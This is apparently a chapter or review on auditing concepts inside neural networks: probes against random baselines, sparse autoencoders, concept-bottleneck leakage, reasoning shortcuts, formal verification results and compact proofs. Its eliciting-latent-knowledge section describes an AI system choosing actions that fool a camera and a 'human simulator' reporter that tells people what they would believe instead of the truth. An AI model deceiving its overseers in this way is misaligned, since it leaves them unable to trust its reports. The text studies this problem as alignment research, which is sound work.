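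If an ontology has 1,000 concepts, about 50 would have a p below 0.05 by chance even if the network had learned none of them. The usual correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00005, and p can only get that low with at least 19,999 random copies. It would take less computation to calculate one score for the whole ontology, such as the number of concepts with a probe accuracy above 90%, and compare it with the scores of 20 random copies.

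Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 dictionary items and then used the descriptions to judge which words activate each item. As a control, the researchers replaced the trained model's input vectors with random noise, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared.

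In the largest model, the descriptions worked about equally well for the trained and randomised versions, while the control was close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in small models. Items from random models mostly responded to one word, such as "trainers" or "small". Such an item is easy to describe, but it only shows that the word was in the text. In later layers of the trained models, items, including one for economic development, responded to a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score for the descriptions is poor evidence that autoencoders find something in trained models, not that they find nothing. An auditor could check how many different words activate an item before adding it to an ontology.

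*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead, either by fixing parts of it at random values or by keeping its directions close to random starting points. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on language model activations.

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
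|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts by changing items | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it involves an intervention. A dictionary can be useful for changing a network's output even if its items are not the concepts the network works with. However, one of the baselines is less random than it sounds. It requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting point, which may be enough to learn a good deal.

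The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed these activations about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. An ontology built from such a dictionary would lack most of the rare concepts.

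### When several explanations fit

Comparisons with random networks can rule out an explanation, but several others may remain. Suppose the camera network reports a priority vehicle if it detects a siren or flashing lights, and every ambulance has both. Removing either concept alone from an ambulance's activation doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. An auditor who removed only one concept at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

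Méloux and colleagues analyse a small network with this structure. Three explanations reproduce its output perfectly: the first pathway alone, the second alone, or both together. The first two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The auditor can rule out both by adding a concept where it is absent. Giving a taxi the siren score of an ambulance changes the output to "priority vehicle", which rules out the explanation based only on lights. Giving another taxi the lights score of an ambulance rules out the explanation based only on sirens.

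We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones is an open problem in a large network, where a backup pathway might be active only in certain situations, such as at night. More interventions can rule out further explanations, but one explanation's high accuracy never shows that an incompatible one would do worse. Méloux and colleagues cite an earlier exhaustive study of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. They recommend reporting every explanation that fits. For an ontology, this could mean publishing the axioms shared by all versions that fit and listing the other axioms as alternatives.

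### Networks trained on named concepts

One way to try to avoid these problems is to build the concepts into the network, as in a concept bottleneck model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes such a model as an encoder that maps the input to a list of named concepts and a head that computes the output from that list. People label the concepts in the training data, so there seems to be nothing left to extract.

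A concept's score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which is called leakage. Suppose the encoder gives sirens on ambulances a score of 0.91 and sirens on police cars a score of 0.99. Both scores mean "siren present", but the head can use the difference to tell the vehicles apart. The explanation "ambulance, because it has a siren" is then incomplete. Leakage can also make a correct edit produce a wrong answer. If someone who is certain that an ambulance has a siren sets the score to 1, the head might change its answer from "ambulance" to "police car".

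Whether leakage can arise depends partly on how the head is trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes three methods: training the head on the true concept labels, on the scores of an already trained encoder, or together with the encoder. A head trained only on true labels has no access to the differences between scores, so it can't learn to use them. Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that this reduces leakage without eliminating it. For example, the encoder might mislabel a concept that the task hardly needs and so pass other information to the head.

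*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more each predicted concept reveals about the output than its true value does. On a single random seed, the leakage score was 0.052 for the standard design and 0.108 for a variant called ProbCBM. Another variant, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score isn't evidence that a model uses its concepts. Other designs have a second route from the input to the head, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing it can make the output much less accurate. An auditor can test for both leakage and a second route by holding the concept labels fixed and replacing everything else that reaches the head with values from another image. If the output changes, the labels don't determine it.

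### Right answers from swapped concepts

Neurosymbolic predictors replace the head with fixed logical rules, which compute the output from the concepts the network recognises. The training data usually has labels only for the outputs, not the concepts, and designers hope the rules will force the network to learn the right concepts.

This can fail even with perfect accuracy. Suppose a machine has two lamps and should raise an alarm if exactly one is on, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The network below has learned to label every lit lamp "off" and every unlit lamp "on".

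| Real lamps | Correct output | Network's concepts | Output from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | No alarm | On, on | No alarm |
| Off, on | Alarm | On, off | Alarm |
| On, off | Alarm | Off, on | Alarm |
| On, on | No alarm | Off, off | No alarm |

A network can get every output right while using the wrong concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They show that such shortcuts are optimal solutions to the training problem, so better optimisation doesn't remove them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) demonstrates this with the XOR of three bits, which stays the same when any two bits are flipped. The neurosymbolic system DeepProbLog learned the wrong concepts for this task.

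Interchange interventions can't reveal the swap either. If the auditor copies the first lamp's concept from one picture to another, the network gives exactly the output that the rule predicts, because the copied value and the other lamp's value are both inverted. The network uses two concepts in the way the rule describes, but their names are the wrong way round. The auditor can discover this only by comparing the concepts with pictures in which someone has labelled the lamps.

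According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), reasoning shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. A network that learns to recognize digits from their sums could swap 1 and 2 and still get 1 + 2 = 3 right. If the data also includes 1 + 1 = 2, the network reads both 1s as 2s and answers 4, an error that training can correct. More varied tasks therefore help if they break the symmetry.

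An auditor can also look for symmetries in an extracted ontology. If its only axioms are that ambulances and fire engines are emergency vehicles and that nothing is both an ambulance and a fire engine, swapping the two names leaves the axioms unchanged, so no reasoner could detect that an extraction method had mixed them up.

### Minimum tests for an extracted ontology

An auditor who wants to claim that a network uses an extracted ontology should check at least the following:

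1. Each concept agrees with people's labels on new examples, including hard negatives. Where labels are missing, the auditor lists the exchanges of names that would leave every axiom unchanged.
2. The extraction method scores clearly higher on the trained network than on at least 20 copies with random weights.
3. For every axiom behind an important conclusion, interchange interventions give the predicted output on new pairs. The report separates pairs for which the output should change from pairs for which it should not.
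4. Adding a concept has the predicted effect as well as removing it, and the auditor also tries removing it together with likely substitutes.
5. Changes of the same size in random directions have much less effect.
6. The auditor fixes the type of alignment map in advance, preferably a rotation, and tests it on kinds of objects that played no part in training it. The same procedure fails on random networks.
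7. If the claim is that the concepts determine the output, replacing everything else in the layer leaves the output unchanged.
8. A plausible rival, such as reflective paint in place of sirens, does worse on the same tests. If it does equally well, the auditor reports both.
9. If the concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, the important axioms also hold for dictionaries trained with other seeds.

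## Proving properties of the network itself

Tests and interventions cover only the inputs somebody tried. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to cover the rest by reasoning from the network's weights. It takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and returns a proof that the property holds for every input in the set, a counterexample, or nothing if it runs out of time.

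### Bounds and search

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = a + b, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. A verifier can't try all the inputs, because there are infinitely many, but it has other options:

1. **Intervals.** The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is too high to prove the property. This calculation ignores the fact that a and b are never large at the same time.
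2. **Linear bounds.** For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. So a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel in the sum, which leaves y ≤ 1 and proves the property.
3. **Splitting into cases.** If x₁ ≥ x₂, then b = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise a = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The network is linear within each case, so a standard solver can find the exact maximum.

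If the property were y ≤ 0.9, no valid bound could prove it, and splitting would lead to the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes two popular families of verifiers. Abstract interpretation pushes a whole set of inputs through the layers at once, as the first two options do. Deductive verification gives every neuron a variable, writes the network as one logical formula, and adds the negation of the property. If a solver shows that this formula has no solution, no input violates the property.

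Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Hardness and scale

Guy Katz and his co-authors proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs. It is in NP because a linear solver can confirm that a counterexample exists if it is given which neurons are on for that counterexample. It is as hard as anything in NP because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three parts each.

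*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of this kind, with one hidden neuron for each clause and two for each variable. In one possible construction, the clause "p or not q or r" becomes the neuron ReLU(q − p − r), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. For each variable p, ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output can exclude values that are neither true nor false. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve 3-SAT fast.

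A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks therefore exists only if P = NP. Even if P ≠ NP, verification may not require exponential time, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential.

Worst cases are a poor guide to the networks people build. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by combining linear bounds with splitting. The table shows some of the results.

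| Networks | Parameters | Input dimensions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

Some properties of the collision-avoidance networks originally took days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

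A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five numbers vary. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. The vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the people who proposed them shrank them to keep verification feasible. Language models with billions of parameters are well beyond what these tools can verify.

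Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stay correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce proofs of the properties they claim to verify. Auditors could then check these proofs with a separate program, without trusting the verifier.

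### A formal meaning for "pedestrian"

Most of the competition's image problems concern tiny changes to a particular photograph. An auditor would rather prove that a network follows a rule such as "if there is a pedestrian, brake", but "pedestrian", like "ambulance", has no definition in pixels. As Xie and colleagues point out about stop signs, anyone with such a definition could program a detector directly and wouldn't need machine learning.

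Their solution is to let a second network define the concept. Call the network under examination f and the second one, a pedestrian detector, g. The property becomes:

for every image x, if g(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "brake"

The claim that network f brakes whenever network g reports a pedestrian is about the outputs of two networks, so a deductive verifier can check it. The verifier writes both networks as formulas over the same input and searches for an input where g reports a pedestrian and f doesn't brake. Xie and colleagues built this on Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantially changing its core.

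They tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with very small networks. For the first property below, for example, the traffic-sign networks had three hidden layers of 12 neurons and took images of 16 × 16 pixels. There were three kinds of property:

- If g recognises the class c, then f outputs c.
- If an image resembles the training data and f assigns it to class c, then f is confident. Here g is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and an image counts as similar to the data if g reproduces it well.
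- Two networks with different designs give almost the same outputs.

Of 2,200 verification tasks, the program proved only the 50 about the first property for traffic signs. It ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples for the rest. This isn't surprising, since nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties. Xie and colleagues think the traffic-sign networks succeeded because of the low resolution. But the property would also hold, whatever f outputs, if g never detected the class anywhere in the input set. An auditor should rule this out by using the verifier to search for an input on which g detects the class.

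Verification with the autoencoder produced more useful counterexamples than ordinary verification. The researchers found counterexamples that resembled the original data, which a developer could learn from. Without the autoencoder, counterexamples to the second property were often random noise, and the researchers could not find one that looked like a digit.

The proof covers only what the reference network g classifies as a pedestrian. If g misses people in wheelchairs, f may ignore them too and still pass. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different design, though both networks may still miss the same cases. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

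Such a proof lets an auditor use g's error rate to limit f's. If the proof is correct, f fails to brake for a pedestrian only when g misses that pedestrian. So if tests show that g misses at most 1% of pedestrians, f fails to brake for at most 1% of them under the same conditions. The auditor could get a similar figure by testing f directly on the same pictures, but one well-tested g can be reused for many versions of f, with only a new proof needed for each version.

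The image generators in the competition address the same problem differently. A generator produces images of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The set of inputs is every image the generator produces for these settings. This approach also depends on a learned model, since the proof doesn't cover vehicles that the generator can't depict.

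### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a detector for every concept takes a lot of labelled data. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, get their concepts from CLIP instead. They studied ResNet18, an image network, on photographs in ten classes, such as truck, car and frog. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the network into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a head, which turns these numbers into a score for each class. The head of this network is a single linear layer.
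2. Get a direction for each concept by running captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object" through CLIP and averaging the results.
3. Train a linear map, plus a constant, from the network's 512 numbers to CLIP's activations for the same images. This map accounted for 79% of the variation on test images.
4. Define a concept's strength in an image as the cosine similarity between the mapped activation and the concept's direction.
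5. Look for an activation that violates a property such as "if the network predicts truck, wheels are stronger than ears".

The last step takes only seconds. Both similarities have the length of the same mapped activation in the denominator, so comparing them cancels this length and leaves a linear inequality. The head is also linear, so a linear solver is enough.

The photographs came with labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it, and formed 522 comparisons between relevant and irrelevant attributes. Most of the comparisons for trucks and cars held on nearly all test images, though those for trucks that involved "text" held less often. The researchers then tried to prove only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images.

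For each class, the researchers recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers and searched the resulting box for violations. The violations were smaller when they used only correctly classified images, and smaller still when they divided the class into groups with similar activations. In three of these 21 smaller boxes, nothing violated any property, but each contained only one activation. The researchers concluded that the properties hold only in small regions.

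A counterexample in a box may be irrelevant, because a box can contain activations that no image produces. If some trucks have the activation (1, 0) and others (0, 1), the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), even if no image produces either. A proof for the box still holds for every image whose activation falls inside it, and while the system is running, a program can check whether each new image's activation is in the box.

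This proof is also relative to a learned model, and it covers less of the network than the one with a pedestrian detector. It starts from the activation, so it cannot show that a picture of wheels produces the activation for wheels. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly, but when the researchers mapped ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also labelled it a ship. The map reproduces the network's representation of the picture, including any mistakes. This helps check whether the head combines concepts sensibly, but not whether the concepts are right.

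### Proving an axiom

The same technique could prove that the network's labels satisfy the axioms on every input in scope, which is the premise missing from proofs about an ontology. Suppose two probes read a layer with two units, h₁ and h₂. The label "ambulance" applies if h₁ ≥ 1, and "vehicle" applies if 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ ≥ 0.5. A solver can search for an activation that is labeled "ambulance" but not "vehicle".

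If the units can take any value, the activation (1, −1) is an exception to Ambulance ⊑ Vehicle, because it counts as an ambulance but has a vehicle score of −0.2. When activations have no limits, a subsumption between two linear probes with different directions always has exceptions. But if the layer ends in a ReLU, h₂ is never negative, so every ambulance has a vehicle score of at least 0.6. Ambulance ⊑ Vehicle then holds for every possible image, including untested ones.

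Probes on a real layer have hundreds of weights, some of them negative, so the proof would also need upper bounds on the activations. A verifier would have to derive these bounds from the earlier layers, and it could prove fewer axioms if they were loose.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

Verifiers usually work from a network's architecture and weights, without an explanation of what its parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task they call Max-of-K. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

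The trained network uses a simple algorithm. It pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most. To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote calculations that take a network's weights and return a number, and proved that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 such strategies, including these:

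| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the attention pattern to group small numbers together | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same, but bounds some of the parts separately | About 2 million | 34.9% |

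The second proof works because attention computes a weighted average. The proof covers the input (50, 12, 31, 7) by checking inputs made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7). If the network gets all of these right, it also gets (50, 12, 31, 7) right.

The last two rows show that better reasoning can improve the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. Bounding each part separately allows the number to be 5 in one part and 60 in the other, which can't happen. Adding the intervals for a and b in the network with two neurons makes the same mistake. The better proof avoids most of this error by moving the average effect of the shared number into one of the parts.

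Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs that simplified the attention pattern in the same way, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fit the simplification more closely. So the strength of a guarantee is also evidence about whether an explanation describes the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, since the tightness of the bound indicates how accurate an explanation is and the length of the proof indicates how simple it is.

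### How small errors add up

Even a good explanation leaves something out. In the Max-of-K network, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and one component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next, so ignoring the rest does little harm. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, and the errors in the individual matrices are also small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

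Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors." The errors look like noise, which rarely adds up in the worst possible way, but a proof has to account for the case where it does. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

The problem grows with depth. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of K and its own simplification adds an error r, the error bound after layer l is

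εₗ = K εₗ₋₁ + r

With K = 2 and r = 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. If the errors were independent and the layers didn't magnify them on average, the typical error would be about 0.03. Gross and colleagues mention reporting a typical error instead of the worst case as a possible way forward, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### Larger models

Later work has had mixed success. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to small networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy.

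In these studies, researchers had to work out the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one list of features. The main tests used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The method gave useful bounds for some single layers, but for the whole model the errors added up until the bound was too loose to guarantee anything.

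One source of error is that a neuron usually responds to several features together, so one can't work out the effect of each feature separately. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from features to a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with the penalty, compared with 10% without it. This is encouraging because people can train a dictionary to make proofs easier. The trade-off between concentrating a neuron's input in one feature and reconstruction looked much the same in Pythia language models across three orders of magnitude in size. However, the researchers don't yet consider the proof method practical for large models.

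Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a local guarantee, whereas those of Gross and colleagues cover every possible input to their small transformer. They take an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which words receive the most, and try to prove that it still holds when the input changes slightly. Their method preserves the constraint that attention weights add up to exactly 1, which plain intervals lose. For example, if two weights each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, intervals allow a sum anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4.

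### What an ontology adds

An ontology can help with the specification. An auditor might want a car to brake for every vulnerable road user. If the ontology says that pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users are vulnerable road users, a reasoner can turn this into a separate requirement for each class. The auditor then needs a detector or a concept direction for each class, and will notice if wheelchair users have none. A single network trained to detect "vulnerable road users" could miss wheelchair users without anyone noticing.

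An ontology can also shorten the proof by dividing it into two parts, one from the image to the concepts and one from the concepts to the output. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the second part has 1,024 combinations to check. If an axiom rules out any two concepts occurring together, only 11 remain, one for each concept and one for none. This shortcut is valid only if the network's labels satisfy the axiom, which must be proved separately.

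The second part must also account for everything else in the layer. Suppose the camera network reports a priority vehicle if a score exceeds 1, and a siren adds 2 to this score. If 1,000 other directions can each add or subtract up to 0.01, they could together lower the score by 10 in the worst case, so the proof fails. If their effects are independent, their combined effect is usually less than 0.4, and the siren almost always determines the output. Causal tests would then probably show that the network uses the siren concept as the ontology predicts, even though the proof fails.

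An auditor can prove more by finding out what those directions do. If 900 of them respond only to text on signs and can't affect the score when no sign is in view, a proof limited to scenes without signs has to allow for only the other 100, which can lower the score by at most 1. The siren contributes 2, so the score is then at least 1, which is exactly the threshold, and the auditor would have to explain only a few more directions.

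## Translating concepts that people do not share

Probes, interventions and proofs mostly start from a concept that somebody can name, such as "siren" or "pedestrian". A network may also use concepts that people have no word for. Suppose the camera network has a direction for anything likely to enter the car's lane within two seconds, which covers some pedestrians, some cyclists and a rolling bin. A method that names concepts from a fixed list picks the closest term, perhaps "pedestrian", which hides that the list lacks the real concept. Formal concept analysis avoids this mistake but leaves its concepts unnamed.

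People can often work out what an unnamed concept means by looking at examples. It gets much harder when the network distinguishes situations that look the same to people.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe such a situation, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor's internal state would probably represent the theft, because the theft is why the video looks the way it does.

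The proposed remedy is a "reporter", a further piece of network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit all of these labels:

- A **direct translator** finds the variables that represent the diamond's location and translates them into an answer.
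- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when people can't detect the theft, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel some training examples, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

A probe is a simple reporter, so an auditor who uses one has the same problem on a smaller scale. A siren probe trained on people's labels might learn to detect whether a person would see a siren rather than whether one is present. The difference hardly matters for sirens, but it would matter for a concept like "the camera is showing a false picture".

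Direct translation can be easy. If the predictor stores what is at every position in space, and people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", the reporter only has to find the diamond's position and check which description fits. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" more narrowly than usual, for cases where the predictor makes inferences using an unfamiliar probabilistic model. They think an AI system is unlikely to model the world purely as atoms, and they worry more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are not abstractions that a person would recognise.

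They looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator, and found a way around each of these:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why it might work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, a translator only a dictionary | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary is more complex |
| Computation time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people may be cheap if the training questions need only easy inferences |
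| Reading the predictor's last steps | A translator can answer before the predictor has finished the video | The predictor may establish that nobody would notice a theft before it establishes whether one happens |
| Working with many predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense if it finds another |

These are worst-case arguments, in which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, so they don't show that a real network would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also restrict the problem to clear cases, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake, and exclude ambiguous ones, such as a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years.

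### A reporter that trains its successor

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to their report, assumes that somebody has solved the problem and asks what would follow. The argument has three premises:

1. **Safety.** The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may wrongly answer "no".
2. **Generalisation.** It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the "easy set", the cases from which its training labels came.
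3. **Repetition.** One can add its "yes" answers to the training data and find another predictor whose internal state allows a safe reporter to go further still.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 possible plans keep the diamond in the vault, and people can recognise 100 of these. The first reporter approves at least one more. Since the reporter is never wrong when it answers "yes", this answer is as good as a human label. A second reporter, trained on the human labels and the first reporter's "yes" answers, approves at least one more plan. After at most 500 rounds, the reporters together approve all 600 good plans and no bad ones.

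This result seems too good, because some of those plans may be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to judge them. The post gives the example of a paragliding event that distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence, the organisers could sensibly classify the pilot in several ways, depending on what they wanted the distinction for. A reporter that extends a concept to every case has to make such choices, and one that stops at unclear cases has to recognise when a choice is needed. The post argues that both abilities require knowledge of people's values, which a set of factual labels about simple cases doesn't seem to contain.

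The post was written to find a proof of impossibility, but it does not contain one. It derives no formal contradiction and doesn't show that the rounds converge when there are infinitely many cases. Even with such a proof, people could still study a network piece by piece. The proof would only rule out doing so automatically, with a guarantee, from a limited set of labels.

### Where the argument is weak

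Several commenters on *Implications of automated ontology identification* objected to the third premise. One of them used the post's other example, a reporter that decides whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. If the easy set contains only essays below a certain length, the reporter can handle a longer essay that ends in a blank space by deleting the space and trying again. Each round then adds new cases, but the rounds can go on forever without classifying any essay that is hard for reasons other than trailing spaces. "At least one more case" is therefore a much weaker guarantee than it sounds. Those defending the post accepted this and suggested requiring each round to solve a certain share of the remaining cases.

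The safety premise has to be exact, too. Another commenter imagined a vault with 20 switches, which has about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the reporters approve the safe settings one at a time and are wrong once in 1,024 cases, they will add about 512 wrong labels. Accepting only cases that several reporters approve may reduce the error rate, but this works poorly if the reporters make the same mistakes.

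Other commenters pointed out that repeated rounds cannot extract more information from the labels than the labels contain. The reply was that the rounds might just be steps in one long calculation, but this does not settle how much information the labels contain.

I think the best objection is that the post argues from cases its own definition excludes. It first includes only cases in which the question has an objective answer. This rules out a plan that grinds the diamond to dust, because it is unclear whether the diamond is then still in the vault. Later, the post calls it implausible that a reporter could handle cases in which the meaning of the question depends on people's values. If those cases are included after all, the premises become so demanding that nobody should expect them to hold. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and the system could then choose among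 the plans that clearly keep the diamond safe.

The defence of the argument is that ambiguity can be hard to recognise. Suppose a surgical robot finds a plan that turns a dog into its own mirror image. The dog looks healthy and every organ works, but its molecules now have the opposite handedness from those in all food on Earth, so it starves. Mirroring a diamond does no harm. A reporter may have learned from its labels that moving or rotating an object changes nothing important, and those labels contain no evidence that mirroring is different for dogs. The reporter could refuse to judge any mirrored object, but it would then reject harmless plans that a less careful system would accept.

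An auditor will meet milder versions of this problem. For example, if a family converts an old ambulance into a camper van, it still counts as an ambulance for judging how much room it needs, but not for deciding whether it may pass a red light. The auditor can avoid much of the difficulty by stating what a concept is for and letting the probe abstain on cases unlike its training data.

### When one model's concepts must be in another

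Translation would be easier if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because the most efficient ways to summarise the world depend mainly on the world rather than on who is summarising it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this under strict conditions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing. Two properties of a latent variable matter:

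- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, the two observations are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** each observation on its own is enough to determine the variable.

One can work out the temperature of a gas from either of two distant portions of it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion provide no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

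If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, then Bob's determines Alice's, even if Bob has never thought of her concept. This is because each observation contains the information in Alice's variable, and Bob's variable accounts for everything the two observations share. Conversely, if Alice's variable mediates and she wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, hers must also be redundant, because Bob could use one of the observations as his latent variable. The results still hold under small violations of the conditions.

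Suppose the left and right halves of a picture are each enough to recognise an ambulance. Any model that fully explains how the two halves are related must contain the information that there is an ambulance. But a network trained only to decide when to brake doesn't need to explain that relation, so the theorem may not apply to it. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the calculation from Bob's variable to Alice's can be, and with a complicated enough alignment map, one can find almost any algorithm in a network. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observation determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the observations have in common.

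### Making the whole world-model readable

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* bases a research proposal on the natural abstraction hypothesis. It suggests learning to read everything an AI system represents about the world, but not its plans or goals. Developers could then redirect the system towards a concept they had found in its world-model, or keep only the world-model and train a new decision-making part on top of it.

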